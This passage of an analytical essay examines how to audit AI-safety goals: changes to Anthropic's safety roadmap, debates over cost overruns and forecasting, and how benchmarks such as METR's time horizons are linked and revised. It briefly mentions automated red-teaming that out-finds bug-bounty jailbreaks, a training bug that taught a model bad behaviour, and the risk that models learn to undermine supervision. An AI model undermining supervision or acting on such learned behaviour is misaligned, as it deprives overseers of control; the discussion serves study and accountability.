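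The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps the records of customers' use that it needs to detect misuse. In the goal's summary, Anthropic promised a report and new roadmap goals based on it. In the details, it said that within six weeks of the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. Anthropic announced within the six weeks that it would not publish a new goal, explaining that it was already working on a major data-retention project and didn't need a public deadline for it. Anthropic therefore met the goal as the details defined it, but someone who relied on the summary would say that it dropped half the goal.

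Adding two areas to "leveling up" may not have made the goal harder, because the pass mark is a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. Suppose the list had 20 items and a strong majority meant 75%, so that 15 would pass. With four more items, the pass mark rises to 18. If Anthropic finished all four new items, it could pass with only 14 of the original 20, which would have failed before. The addition is sensible because Anthropic is building more of its own data centres and their physical security now matters more, but a careful auditor would still track the original items separately.

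### The secure environment gets a new date

One of the two security projects was a small-scale prototype of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, on isolated networks. On 2 April Anthropic promised to complete Phase 1, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September. It said it was shifting the relevant resources to "leveling up", where it expected a greater benefit to safety.

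The wording of Phase 1 stayed the same, so only the date and the resources changed. The first plan allowed 43 days and the second 181. This delay doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong, because Anthropic moved the resources elsewhere and nobody can tell whether 43 days would have been enough.

The entry contains a second possible reason. Anthropic wrote that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. It still planned to finish Phase 1, so this was not its stated reason for the delay, but doubts about a project make it easier to take people off it. 33 of the 43 days had passed, so the team presumably already knew it would miss the date. The auditor should probably write "after" in the last field, but note that the decision to move resources may have come earlier and caused the miss.

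The February wording is more favorable to Anthropic than the April one. Under it, each project should lead to "a working answer to the key open questions within 6 months", which, counted from 2 April, means by early October. The new date is just within that limit.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made an inventory of the controls it needed, and had gone further than Phase 1 required by running workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. But it had not focused on physical security controls, "in favor of other work". The project's description had included such controls since February, although Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis. Whether Anthropic lowered the goal therefore depends on whether the goal was Phase 1 or the whole project. In effect this was a constructive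 change in reverse, since Anthropic dropped part of the work without a formal order and the public learned of it only when it reported the result.

The log also records a correction that did not change the goal. Until 29 July, the roadmap's main text gave the Phase 1 deadline as 15 September. Anthropic then corrected this, as a typing error, to 30 September, the date already given in the entry of 5 May. An auditor who had saved only the main text could easily have accused Anthropic of quietly extending the deadline by 15 days.

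### "Provable inference" gets a new name

The second security project was a prototype of "provable inference", due on 30 September. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Anthropic described provable inference as a way of "reliably, provably 'signing'" outputs so that anyone checking could attribute them to a specific set of model weights. It was worried that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training. *AViD Workshop 2026*, on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that the technique would also let an auditor or user check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. It quotes the original wording of Anthropic's promise as a public commitment.

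On 19 October Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic (the text fragments that its models take in and produce), which had already caught one harmless glitch. In the same entry, it renamed the project "inference verification". It said the original aim was high assurance in the integrity of the token stream, and that the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary.

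One could fairly code this as only a new name, since the April definition required outputs that people could trace to particular weights, and the prototype checks exactly that. But the definition also included the word "provably", which the new name omits. A mathematical proof that certain weights produced an output is much harder to obtain than a check that would probably expose a swapped model. If such checks now count, more results pass than before, and the goal has become easier. The signing does not settle this, because an ordinary digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which weights produced it.

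The timing also counts slightly against Anthropic, which announced the new name together with the result, 19 days after the deadline. However, the October roadmap still uses "provable inference" in its section on future expectations, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on progress in "provable inference", so Anthropic does not seem to be trying to erase the old name. Knowing how hard the prototype is to fool would settle the question, but the roadmap entry doesn't include that information.

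### The red-teaming goal, declared met early

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways past the safeguards. The February goal was an internal red-teaming method that matched or exceeded the "collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants" at finding jailbreaks. The acceptance test was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

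Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, and the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic gives 6 October as the completion date, 87 days ahead of the target. In February it had only "moderate confidence" of success, so if anything the forecast was too cautious.

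This is a strong result, and Anthropic did not change the goal's wording. But the wording left Anthropic free to choose how to compare a program with a crowd, and it reported on the best submission in each pair, which is not quite the same as measuring the crowd's collective ability. Suppose ten participants each find a different gap in a classifier, and the program finds one gap that is more serious than any of theirs. The program has the best submission, but the crowd has given the company ten gaps to fix. Anthropic says it judges its findings more substantial in aggregate, though its published figures cover only the best submissions.

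Two smaller differences seem unlikely to reverse the result. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used only biological classifiers. The 24 pairs also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because the same eight questions were each used three times. The single tie doesn't matter much either, because 23 wins and a tie would also meet the Responsible Scaling Policy's stricter wording of the goal, which is to perform better than the bounty participants. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, which may clarify what the crowd found in total.

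The bounty could also be criticised as too easy a test. thezvi, reading Anthropic's August Risk Report, got the impression that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. That report covers events up to 15 July, so it doesn't show how the finished system compares. The February text included the hope that the method would help Anthropic stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers. But the acceptance test mentioned only the bounty, so marking Anthropic down for failing to beat the institute would change the goal after the event.

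### The Constitution goal, retired after its date

Claude's Constitution is a public document about the character and principles that Anthropic wants Claude, its family of AI models, to have. The goal of upholding it was due on 1 October, and Anthropic changed the goal's wording once before then. In the February version, Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution "within 90 days of relevant internal updates". From 10 July, the 90 days ran from the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the new text.

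Anthropic called this a clarification. Suppose it had rewritten the Constitution on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on the new text on 1 July. If the old deadline ran from the rewrite, Anthropic would have had to publish by 30 May. The new wording would give it until 29 September, making the goal easier. But "relevant" was vague, and may always have meant updates that affected a model in use. The new wording is also easier to check, because outsiders usually know when a model comes out but not when someone edits an internal document.

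On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal and reported on each part.

| Part of the goal | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done, and Anthropic will continue |
| Check a representative sample of post-training data and rewards against it | Ran the check, found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and stopped running it routinely |
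| Assess models against it, partly with interpretability | Done, with evidence from interpretability in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that the models are aligned | Done, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |

The fourth part, testing the assessment methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, fell short of the original goal by Anthropic's own account. Read literally, the February text expressed "high confidence" in this part, since it excluded only interpretability. But Anthropic also warned in that text that it had done only limited exercises so far and would need to do more. Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall, so it is impossible to tell whether the original goal was too optimistic or priorities changed.

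The second part is harder to judge. Anthropic did run the check, but the goal was to make its measures "more complete and systematic", and a check it no longer runs routinely is hardly systematic. Its reason for stopping routine runs is a good one if the existing reviews catch everything. Citing the August Risk Report, thezvi describes a bug in one dataset that taught an early version of a model to engage in bad behaviour it was only supposed to report. Anthropic noticed and restarted the training from a point before the error. That fits its claim that other safeguards work, but it also suggests that a second check might one day be useful.

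Retiring the goal so late doesn't change the score against the February wording, which is a partial miss, but no dated goal has replaced it. Anthropic says it wants to think about which goals are most effective for alignment, and for now it promises only to keep the public Constitution up to date. Although the company has withdrawn the deadline, it apparently still has the ambition. In its October roadmap, it still says it expects to be consistently carrying out alignment audits and "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" by the time AI can automate research, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

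### Where two careful coders could disagree

Ideally, two coders sort each change into a category separately before they compare notes. The table shows how two careful coders could classify nine changes to the roadmap. It counts the choice of comparison for the red-teaming goal as a change and leaves out new goals.

| Change | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Later date for Phase 1 of the secure environment | Date and resources only | Same |
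| No follow-up goal on data retention | No change, because the details allowed it | Goal made easier |
| New start for the Constitution's 90 days | Clarification | Goal made easier |
| Correction of 15 September to 30 September | Typing error | Same |
| No focus on physical controls in the secure environment | No change, because Phase 1 did not require them | Goal made easier |
| "Inference verification" in place of "provable inference" | New name only | Goal made easier |
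| Red-teaming figures based on the best submissions | Fair use of the original test | Goal made easier |
| Two more areas in "leveling up" | Goal made harder | Goal made different |
| End of the Constitution goal | Goal dropped | Same |

The coders agree on only three of the nine cases. If the dropped goal is counted as easier, the first coder finds one change that made a goal easier and the second finds six. Reporting both counts is better than averaging them, because the coders disagree over vague wording that Anthropic could fix in its next set of goals. For instance, they would not have disagreed about data retention if the summary had matched the details.

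### Did Anthropic lower goals because it couldn't meet them?

When Anthropic launched the roadmap, it said it would strive to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". To show that Anthropic had broken this promise, an auditor would need to find a goal that became easier, and evidence that inability was the reason. The second coder listed many changes that may have made a goal easier, but the log contains almost no evidence that Anthropic made them because it couldn't meet the goal. Anthropic's stated reasons are that other work mattered more, that a check was redundant, that a wording needed clarifying or that it wanted to think again, and never that it tried and failed.

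That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can describe almost any failure as a choice. If a team is struggling, its managers may decide its people would be more useful elsewhere, and then the inability and the change of priorities are both real. The Norwegian software managers in the first section also tended to blame missed estimates on things outside their control, without necessarily being dishonest. This is a particular problem for the roadmap, which the policy says exists to push through work that is hard to prioritise and can conflict with commercial interests. The roadmap can't do that if "we had other priorities" is always an acceptable reason.

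Some reasons for changing a goal are easier to check than others. In May, Anthropic said it was moving resources to another security goal on the same roadmap, due in July 2027. Success on that goal would make the explanation more credible. In October, it said only that it had neglected physical controls "in favor of other work", which could mean more urgent security work or a product launch.

Some recorded changes went in the other direction. Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal early and widened its security list. It also added a policy proposal on independent evaluators, due on 15 December 2026, and a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due a month later. A company that was steadily lowering its standards would probably not do this. In his review at the launch, thezvi objected that Anthropic could change the contents of its new policy at any time, so everything depended on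 trust. That is still true of the roadmap, but because Anthropic keeps the old wordings, readers can at least see most of what it has changed.

The record so far shows no clear breach. The closest case is the red-teaming of alignment arguments, where Anthropic did less than it intended, gave no reason, and retired the goal soon after the deadline. Its policy, at least in the February version, requires each Risk Report to cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The August report only covers the period up to mid-July, so the Constitution goal belongs in the next report, due by February 2027 under the policy's schedule. Anthropic could use that report to explain which exercises it left out and whether it couldn't do them or decided not to.

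## When newly discovered difficulty counts as a changed goal

The work needed to reach a goal can grow even when the goal's wording stays the same. Suppose the lie-detector team is a year into its two-year plan when it notices that it can't tell a model's lies from its honest mistakes. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is lying only if it knows the right one. Before the team can test its detector, it needs a way to establish what the model believes, a step that takes six months and wasn't in the plan.

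One reading is that the goal never changed. A lie detector always had to tell lies from mistakes, so the forecast was wrong. The other is that nobody could have estimated the time for a step nobody knew about, so the two-year plan described a different, easier job. If estimating error is what remains when the goal is held as first stated, the six months count as estimating error. People who favour the other reading would answer that this requires forecasters to do the impossible.

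Discovered work is work that the original goal always required but the plan did not list. Added work is work that someone chose to include after the team set its baseline. An auditor can tell them apart by asking whether the tool could have passed its original acceptance test without the extra work. The tool could not have passed while confusing mistakes with lies, so the missing step of separating them is discovered work. A Chinese version is added work because the tool didn't need one to pass.

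In *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, Andalib and Mills describe a Norwegian example of a changed goal and one of a forecasting error. The upgrade of an old ski jump grew into two new hills and a large arena for a 2007 competition, most of which a simple upgrade did not need. The Oslo Opera House did need changes to the surrounding roads, but the first estimate left them out, and they ended up costing more than the opera house.

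### Bias or changes of scope

Researchers who study transport projects have argued for over twenty years about what causes cost overruns. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published a study of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels that blamed overruns on optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticized the study's methods and conclusions in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasize changes in scope and definition between a project's inception and its completion. According to Forster's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (2018), they accept that optimism and deception affect some early cost targets, but see no evidence that these are the main explanation.

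Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that scope changes and difficult ground are causes of overruns but not root causes. Planners know that projects grow and that ground conditions can be unexpectedly difficult, yet they repeatedly underestimate both. On this view, the lie-detector team is at fault even if it could not have named the missing step, because it should have expected to miss something.

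Flyvbjerg's side argues that if planners were making honest mistakes about scope, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, but 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. Some planners also told interviewers that they had kept estimates low to help projects win funding.

Much of the disagreement comes from which budget each side uses as its baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed. They report that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contract signing, and they agree that this baseline is right for judging a contractor.

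Suppose a government approves a road at $100 million. A survey then finds an unstable hillside, so the engineers add a tunnel, and the government signs a contract for $150 million. The road ends up costing $155 million. That is 55% more than the approved figure, and the obvious question is why the government believed that figure. But it is only about 3% more than the contract price, which already includes the tunnel, so there is very little overrun left to attribute to optimism.

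Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian study in which only 34% of projects overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that the study mainly measured costs from after the principal contracts were awarded. It also relied on the assumption that the 68% of projects with no data on early costs had no early overruns. But where the measurement starts can't explain the whole dispute, because one of Love's own studies measured costs from the contract, and by Flyvbjerg and colleagues' count 55 of its 58 projects still overran.

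For an alignment agenda, the public announcement is the closest thing to a decision to build, since funders and new staff act on it. A detailed plan written after a year of pilot experiments is more like a contract. A team will usually look less late if it measures from the detailed plan, because some of the surprises came before the plan was written. Measuring from the plan is a reasonable way to judge how well the team carries it out, but not whether the public was right to believe the announcement.

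### Later replies

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found a gap in Flyvbjerg's argument from the direction of the errors. Governments choose projects partly because they look cheap, and cheap-looking projects are disproportionately ones with underestimated costs. Suppose five roads would each cost $100 million, and the estimates are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million, which are right on average. A government that builds the two with the lowest estimates expects to pay $170 million but pays $200 million, an overrun of 18% without any optimism or lying.

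The same could happen in research. If an organisation considers many problems and announces the ones that look quickest to solve, it will tend to solve them later than it publicly forecast, even if its estimates for the whole list were unbiased.

In Eliasson's Swedish data, cost estimates rose by almost 60% on average before projects were ready to build and by only a few percent afterwards. He blames the government's habit of treating early decisions as final. Early estimates are unavoidably rough, but Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the national plan. He doubts that anyone can tell how much of the increase comes from optimism, misrepresentation or selection, and thinks it matters little, because the remedy in every case is to reconsider projects as their costs rise. The distinction matters more to someone judging a research team, because all three are reasons to forecast a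 later date, but misrepresentation is also a reason to distrust the team's other statements.

The two camps have since moved a little closer. In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues wrote that the science is "far from settled". Chantal Cantarelli had co-written Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply, and another member of the team, Jeffrey Pinto, has written several papers with Love. The team cited a 2022 article in which Love, Pinto and others argued that bias and error together explain poor estimates better than either does alone. In 2026 Andalib and Mills called the choice of starting point perhaps one of the main sources of the debate. They concluded that optimism and misrepresentation, if they apply at all, apply mainly before construction, when the scope is still vague.

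That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a missing step. Both sides use "scope change" to include both an arena that somebody wanted and a road that the building always needed. Flyvbjerg's argument is strongest for the road, since better planning could have identified the need for it, and weaker for the arena, unless promoters usually ask for arenas.

### Who pays for unexpected ground

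Construction contracts specify who pays for unexpected underground conditions. The US government's standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.236-2 Differing Site Conditions* (1984), covers two situations, which lawyers call Type I and Type II. In a Type I case, hidden conditions differ materially from those indicated in the contract, such as a drain where the drawings show solid ground. In a Type II case, the condition must be unknown, unusual, and materially different from what builders ordinarily find in that kind of work, but the contract need not have mentioned it. Drums of chemicals under a farm field would probably qualify. Wet clay would not qualify in a valley where every builder hits it, so the contractor would have to absorb the cost.

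The contractor must give prompt written notice before disturbing the conditions, so that the government can inspect them. If the conditions differ materially and this changes the contractor's costs, the contract price changes too. The price can fall if the ground is easier to work than expected. According to the law firm Ward & Berry's *Differing Site Conditions*, the clause exists to let contractors submit more accurate bids. Without it, a careful contractor would have to charge every client for problems that only a few will have.

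The clause decides who pays, not whether the budget was right. If a contractor hits an uncharted drain, the client pays more than it planned even though the contractor did nothing wrong. Both readings of a missing research step can be right in the same way. A government that was counting on a lie detector within two years doesn't have one, whatever the reason. But a manager deciding whether to trust the team's next estimate might excuse the team for missing a step that no competent researcher would have foreseen.

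The tests in the clause suggest two questions for research, and Flyvbjerg's argument suggests the third.

| Question | Evidence for a different job | Evidence for a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What did the plan assert? | It stated a specific condition that turned out to be false | It said nothing, or mentioned the difficulty as a risk |
| What did people know then? | Nobody had described the difficulty | Earlier work described it, or the team knew and left it out |
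| Would comparable projects have led a forecaster to expect such surprises? | Such projects seldom ran this late | Such projects often ran this late |

A plan's assumptions need more scrutiny in research than in construction. A contractor usually relies on the client's drawings, but a research team writes its own assumptions and could excuse almost any delay by listing enough of them. The milestone record already leaves out assumptions that a team first mentions after a miss, and the rest should count only if they were specific enough to be false. Even a specific assumption may not excuse much if the team knew it might fail. If models learn to undermine supervision during training, OpenAI can fairly say that a condition of its Superalignment forecast failed. But OpenAI had warned of that risk, so it should already have allowed for it in its four-year forecast.

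Hindsight can distort judgments about what people knew, because a missing step often looks obvious once someone has found it. The auditor should therefore look for papers, reviews or internal warnings from before the baseline. The lie-detector team would have a weak case for calling its difficulty newly discovered, since the difference between a lie and a mistake was already well known. The planners of the Oslo Opera House might have an even weaker case, because they may have known the roads were needed and left them out on purpose. Andalib and Mills give the missing roads as an example of underestimation that was sometimes politically or strategically motivated.

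The rule about prompt notice is also worth copying. A team that promptly reports a missing step and keeps records of the experiments that revealed it gives outsiders evidence they can check.

### Forecasting from comparable projects

Reference class forecasting estimates a project's duration or cost from the record of similar finished projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg later applied it to large public works. Planners normally add up the steps they can think of, which Kahneman called taking the inside view. Taking the outside view means looking at how similar plans usually turn out.

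Suppose the lie-detector team finds ten finished projects that built similar research tools and overran their schedules by 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 200%. The median is 35%, so the team should extend its 24-month schedule to about 32 months for an even chance of finishing on time. Eight of the ten overran by 80% or less, so it should allow about 43 months for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg told Forster that clients with a single very large project often choose the 80% level or higher.

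If the team then finishes after 36 months, its overrun is 50%. Four of the ten earlier projects had larger overruns. The team could not have known that it would spend six months studying what models believe, but it could have known that a delay of this size was quite likely. This is the best argument for counting discovered work as a forecasting error, because it holds even if the forecaster could not have predicted the missing step.

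The earlier projects' overruns probably include work that managers added as well as work that the goals always required, so they show how late such projects finish, not how many steps their planners missed. It would be unfair to compare those full overruns with this team's delay minus the time added by the Chinese version.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive results for the method's accuracy, with exceptions. One researcher saw no urgent need for it in Icelandic transport projects because the existing forecasts were good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that it would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones.

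The main difficulty is deciding which past projects count as similar. A broad class such as "software" offers plenty of data, but its members differ widely, while a narrow class is more relevant but may contain only three or four projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the assumption that a project is comparable to past ones "a gross oversimplification of reality". Flyvbjerg accepted that the assumption simplifies, but said it gives better estimates on average than any other simplification. He compared planners who trust their detailed knowledge to gamblers who think understanding the games will let them beat a casino's odds.

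Alignment researchers could say that nobody has solved their problem before, so they have no past success rate to consult. That claim deserves some suspicion, because managers in many fields wrongly believe their projects are one of a kind. Cantarelli calls this uniqueness bias in *Kahneman's legacy in project management*. Flyvbjerg even argues that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects, but he means projects that are new to a particular organisation or place. A city building its first metro can study other cities' metros, but there is no finished attempt to align a superhuman system for researchers to study.

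Love, Ika and Pinto make a related objection in *Homo Heuristicus*, that statistical methods of this kind help with risk but often fail to account for uncertainty. Past projects can show how often a known type of trouble occurs, but they are a poor guide to new types. For a narrow tool such as a lie detector, earlier research tools are probably a usable reference class. For "alignment solved", the auditor should answer the question about comparable projects with "unknown".

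Some missing steps take less work to find. Cantarelli recommends "unpacking" a task, or breaking it into parts before estimating it, to find overlooked steps. If the lie-detector team had written out how it would label one hundred test answers as lies, mistakes or truths, it would probably have noticed the problem in an afternoon.

### When finding the real problem is the result

This accounting can seem unfair to research, which almost always involves steps that nobody could list in advance. A drain in the wrong place is only a nuisance, but an unexpected difficulty may be a research team's most valuable finding. If the lie-detector team shows that nobody can test such a tool without first establishing what a model believes, every later team will benefit.

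This is a good argument for valuing the discovery, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. A team can learn something more valuable than the tool it promised and still have given the wrong date. A team that is stuck and has learned nothing can also make this argument by saying that the real problem turned out to be different.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Scientists often respond to a failed prediction by revising part of their theory, which Lakatos called a problemshift. A problemshift is progressive if the revised theory predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revision only explains away the failure.

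Two revisions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier show how hard this is to judge in advance. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, so he proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859 he explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing unseen matter closer to the Sun, perhaps another planet. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, Vulcan, and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were respectable when Le Verrier made them, since each gave astronomers something new to look for.

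An auditor can apply only half of Lakatos's distinction before the outcome is known. The auditor can check at once whether a team's new account of its problem makes a new prediction, but has to wait to learn whether the prediction is true. Suppose the lie-detector team says that if mistakes are the real problem, at least half its false alarms will come from questions the model gets wrong, and that it will know within three months. The results could prove this wrong. If the team says only that "lying is more complicated than we thought", an auditor may reasonably treat that as an excuse until the team says something definite enough to be proved false.

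Even a vague account might eventually produce useful results. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no time limit. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a limit, scientists can't use the standard to decide when to give up. Lakatos answered, roughly, that they may stay with a struggling programme as long as they don't hide its poor record. Research teams can improve on this a little by setting a date for each new prediction, which makes it a milestone with its own record.

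### Reporting both readings

An auditor should report added work, discovered work and estimating error on separate lines, then give the total estimating error both with and without the discovered work. That way, the auditor doesn't have to choose between the two readings. If the lie detector, with its Chinese version, took three years instead of two, the auditor would divide the extra year among the three lines.

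| Part of the delay | How to recognise it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Added work: the Chinese version | The tool could have passed the original test without it | 3 |
| Discovered work: establishing what models believe | The original test required it, but the plan did not list it | 6 |
| Estimating error on listed work | The plan listed these tasks, and they took longer than forecast | 3 |

The tool is a year late either way, but the estimating error is nine months if the goal stayed the same and three months if the missing step made it a different job. The auditor records their answers to the three questions beside the discovered work, which can help readers decide which total to believe, but doesn't use those answers to move months from one line to another.

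Some work is partly discovered and partly added, and needs to be split. If the team needed to know what three models believed but built a method that works on any model, only the part needed for those three models is discovered work. The rest is added work, even if it is useful.

The hardest part will often be working out how many months an unforeseeable step added. Eliasson reports that Swedish planning documents at best list what planners added to a project or removed from it, and rarely give the cost of each change. Research teams probably keep worse records than road builders. A team that wants credit for an unforeseeable step should record when it started the step and how much staff time it used. Otherwise an auditor can list the step as a reason for the delay but can't say how much of the delay it explains.

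## When the tests change or the models grow stronger

A goal can also become harder or easier because of something outside the project. The lie-detector team promised to catch 95 of 100 planted lies. Suppose the organisation that maintains the list of lies replaces it with a harder one, or the company whose models the team studies releases a stronger model. A change register that lists only edits would have no entry for this, because nobody edited the goal. But a score of 85% may no longer mean what it did when the team made its promise.

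### Linking an old test to a new one

AI researchers often replace a test once every good system scores close to 100%, because they can no longer use it to tell which system is better. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks which found that such scores are now the norm, and they say the field usually responds by writing new benchmarks.

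Suppose the lie-detector team's tool scored 70% on the old test last year and 68% on the new one this year. To find out whether the tool got worse, someone has to run last year's version on the new test. If it scores 56%, the tool has improved by 12 points and the new test is 14 points harder. This method is called linking. Researchers run both tests on the same systems, estimate the difference, and restate the old results in terms of the new test.

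If the team has lost last year's version, it can use other detectors to link the two tests. Suppose three of them scored 60, 70 and 80% on the old test and 47, 56 and 65% on the new one. They lost 13, 14 and 15 points, so the team's old 70% corresponds to about 56%. The loss grows with the score, so subtracting 14 from every old result would be slightly wrong at both ends. Linking fails at the top of the scale, because two detectors that both scored 100% on the old test might score 70% and 90% on the new one. The best time to link two tests is therefore before the old one becomes too easy.

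### METR's revisions of its time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress and has revised it several times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

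p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h.

| Date | What METR changed | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Published the first series, 1.0 | None, since this was the starting point |
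| Early 2026 | Enlarged the set of tasks for series 1.1 and kept the method | Older models got a second estimate, and METR still shows both series |
| 3 March 2026 | Corrected a statistical mistake | Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' moved less |
| 8 May 2026 | Warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable | No figure changed, but the highest ones became much less informative |
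| 20 November 2026 | Added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones | Public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers |

METR enlarged the set because few of its tasks were still difficult for models. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. It also scored models as old as the first GPT-4 on the larger set, as linking requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lets readers switch between the two series and includes a dated log of updates, so they can compare a model's old and new estimates.

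The March correction changed METR's horizon figures even though the models and tasks stayed the same. METR's software had been applying a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the set, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models it tended to come out too short. No single conversion factor can correct both errors, so METR had to recalculate each model's horizon from its original results, which a team that had kept only the published horizons could not have done.

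The corrected horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR (2026) found that other reasonable choices gave quite different estimates. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve had become steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

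Suppose someone had forecast in January 2026 that a public model would reach ten hours by the end of March. The forecast came true on METR's headline figure but failed on the private tasks alone. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the headline figure was the stated test, an auditor can record that it passed ten hours, but this is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

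Forecasts of the growth rate are more robust. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those human times, as large as the spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between any two of them is still right. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

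Even a reliable growth rate doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

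### When two tests measure different things

Linking assumes that both tests measure the same ability and differ only in difficulty. The longer tasks METR added in November probably meet that condition fairly well where a program can check the answer, but the open-ended ones probably don't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an open-ended task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. The old tasks didn't require this kind of judgement, so an auditor should open a separate record for it rather than treat the result as a lower score on the old scale.

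Linking results from different kinds of work can be badly misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do. The gap could also partly reflect differences in what each side counts. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and company staff may give a model jobs that nobody could have finished as stated. Whatever the cause, a company that promised a safeguard for when models can do a week's research might have to apply it much earlier under one measure than under the other. Choosing the measure after the fact would change the goal, just as rewording the threshold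 would. A later section describes how a threshold for automated AI research was reworded.

Safety tests are probably harder to link than capability tests. Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether a machine can do a task is a fact that does not depend on who evaluates it, while people have to construct the criteria for calling a system aligned or safe. Scores on a new honesty test may fall because the test is harder or because its designers changed their minds about what honesty requires. If half-truths now count as lies, a 14-point drop in a detector's score is not due to difficulty alone. The auditor can separate the two causes by running the detector on items that both definitions label the same way and using only those items to link the tests.

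### The method-by-model grid

Models change more often than tests do, and many safety goals refer to "frontier models" without naming any. Suppose a team has a method that catches 80% of the problems researchers have deliberately planted in a model. Two years later the team has a better method, but it catches 75% of the problems planted in a newer model. Someone who saw only these two figures would think the team's methods had become worse.

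To check, the team runs both methods on both models, with the same kinds of planted problems and the same rate of false alarms.

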